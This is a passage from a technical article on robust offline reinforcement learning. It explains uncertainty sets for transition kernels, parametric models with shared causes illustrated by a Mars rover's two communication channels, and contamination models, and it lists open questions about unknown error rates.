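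The resulting guarantee has the same form as Wiesemann and colleagues'. It covers the system as it was when the engineer collected the data, so it still doesn't protect against an adversary who waits until afterward to act.

A Bayesian planner would instead start from a prior belief about the kernel, update it on the data, and keep a set that holds, say, 95% of the updated probability. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to Q-values. It draws sample values for all the actions in a state and encloses them in a box, in the smallest convex shape that contains them, or in an ellipsoid that covers a chosen share of the distribution. Unlike a box, an ellipsoid can account for the values of two actions tending to be wrong in the same direction. The chosen share is easier to interpret than a radius, but it describes the learner's own uncertainty, so the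 set is only as reliable as the model that produced the samples.

### Learning the causes of the errors

Separate intervals leave out what the engineer knows about the physics. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of successful communication at each position is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known weights v₁ and v₂ and unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Each confidence interval for a success probability limits the possible pairs (θ₁, θ₂), and the learner keeps only the pairs that satisfy all the limits.

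Suppose that one position uses only the first channel and has an interval of 0.85 to 0.95 for its success probability, while another uses only the second and has an interval of 0.60 to 0.70. A third position that weights the two channels equally must then have a success probability between 0.725 and 0.825, even if the rover has never been there. If each position's interval were estimated separately, the success probability at that unvisited position could be anything from 0 to 1.

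Shared causes also make it easier to collect enough data. If 100 floor cells have the same probability of slipping, the learner can pool their counts, so 400 visits to each cell provide the 40,000 transitions that each would otherwise need on its own. The approach also suits steady errors such as the worn wheels, which a parametric model can describe with a single number.

Planning is harder, because the possible kernels are linked through θ and the set of them isn't rectangular. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose this set in a series of simpler, larger sets. Planning with a larger set keeps the guarantee valid but makes it more cautious. They report much tighter estimates than separate intervals give.

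The guarantee assumes that the equations are right. If a rock can block the antenna and the model contains only the two channels, the set may not contain the real kernel, however much data the rover collects. A natural repair is to add contamination to the learned model,

p′ = (1−ε)p_θ + εq

with θ for the steady errors and a small ε for everything that the equations leave out. But now the learner has to find θ from data that contain an unknown share of faults, and this is the interval problem that Luo and Gao study. If communication at the first position fails 10% of the time, the channel may be unreliable or a rock may be in the way. At that position the cause makes no difference to the planner. It matters everywhere else, because an unreliable channel will fail at other positions too, while a rock affects only one.

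How much data such a model needs is an open question. Diakonikolas and colleagues list results on unknown ε for settings that include discrete data, regression and missing data, but not Markov decision processes. Markov decision processes might require less data, since a planner needs a bound on a policy's value and can leave θ uncertain where it hardly affects that value. It is also unclear how to choose ε from deployment returns so as to support a worst-case guarantee, or how an agent should update ε while its own actions determine which transitions it sees.
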